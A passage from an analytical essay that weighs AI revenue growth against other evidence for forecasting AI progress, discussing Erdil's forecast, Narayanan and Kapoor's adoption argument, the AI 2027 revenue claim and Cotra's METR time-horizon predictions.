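The same revenue data can therefore support a forecast of less than three years or of almost two decades. The disagreement is about future growth rates and the share of the value that AI companies can charge for, which can't be determined from past revenue.

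Some of Erdil's evidence has weakened since April 2025. AI revenue per unit of computing power had not grown between ChatGPT's release and then, and Erdil saw no reason to expect a dramatic increase. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has since grown about twice as fast as the world's AI computing power, although part of that may be because the two companies now have a larger share of the chips. Their revenue growth also sped up until mid-2026, whereas Erdil's forecast assumed it would slow down. Their slower growth since August fits the forecast better.

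Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that capability trends reveal much about economic effects. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the products companies build with them and from the adoption of those products. They expect adoption to be limited by how fast people and institutions can change. Their best argument is a historical comparison with electric motors, which did little for factories until owners redesigned buildings and work around them, which took decades. On this view, revenue mostly measures adoption, and it can grow fast in software, where there are few obstacles, without growing fast elsewhere.

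Adoption alone does not explain why revenue growth accelerated for two years, or why most of Anthropic's sales come from recent models. Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the adoption surveys and executives' reports much better than it fits these revenue figures. Revenue from a heavily regulated field such as medicine would be a more direct test. If it grew as fast as coding revenue has, that would mean institutions slow adoption less than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

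### Forecasters who checked their own predictions

Critics of fast forecasts have also made mistakes. The scenario *AI 2027*, which AI Futures Project published in 2025, had the leading AI company earning $140 billion in 2027. *Comments on “AI 2027”* called this implausible, partly because OpenAI itself did not expect to pass $125 billion until 2029. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion in October 2026. Its growth had slowed since July to a pace that would double the run rate in nine and a half months, but even at that pace it would reach $140 billion by the middle of 2027. The criticism still looks reasonable for OpenAI, whose run rate is flat at $50 billion.

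Cotra made two forecasts of METR's time horizon a few weeks apart, one too low and the other, so far, too high. In January 2026, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. In a Planned Obsolescence post a month later, she called her software forecasts much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. She now guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November figure was about 40 hours, on a different set of tasks. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, the January forecast was about three months too slow and the February guess is, so far, nearly six months too fast. Both errors are small compared with the range of forecasts consistent with the revenue data.

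Cotra also gives a reason why time horizons may become less informative. Nobody can usefully divide a one-hour debugging job among several people, but a month-long software project breaks fairly easily into smaller pieces. An agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by splitting them up and keeping good records. Its time horizon could jump from weeks to years with only a modest improvement in its underlying abilities. Customers would still pay for how useful the finished projects were, so revenue may become a relatively better gauge as tasks get longer.
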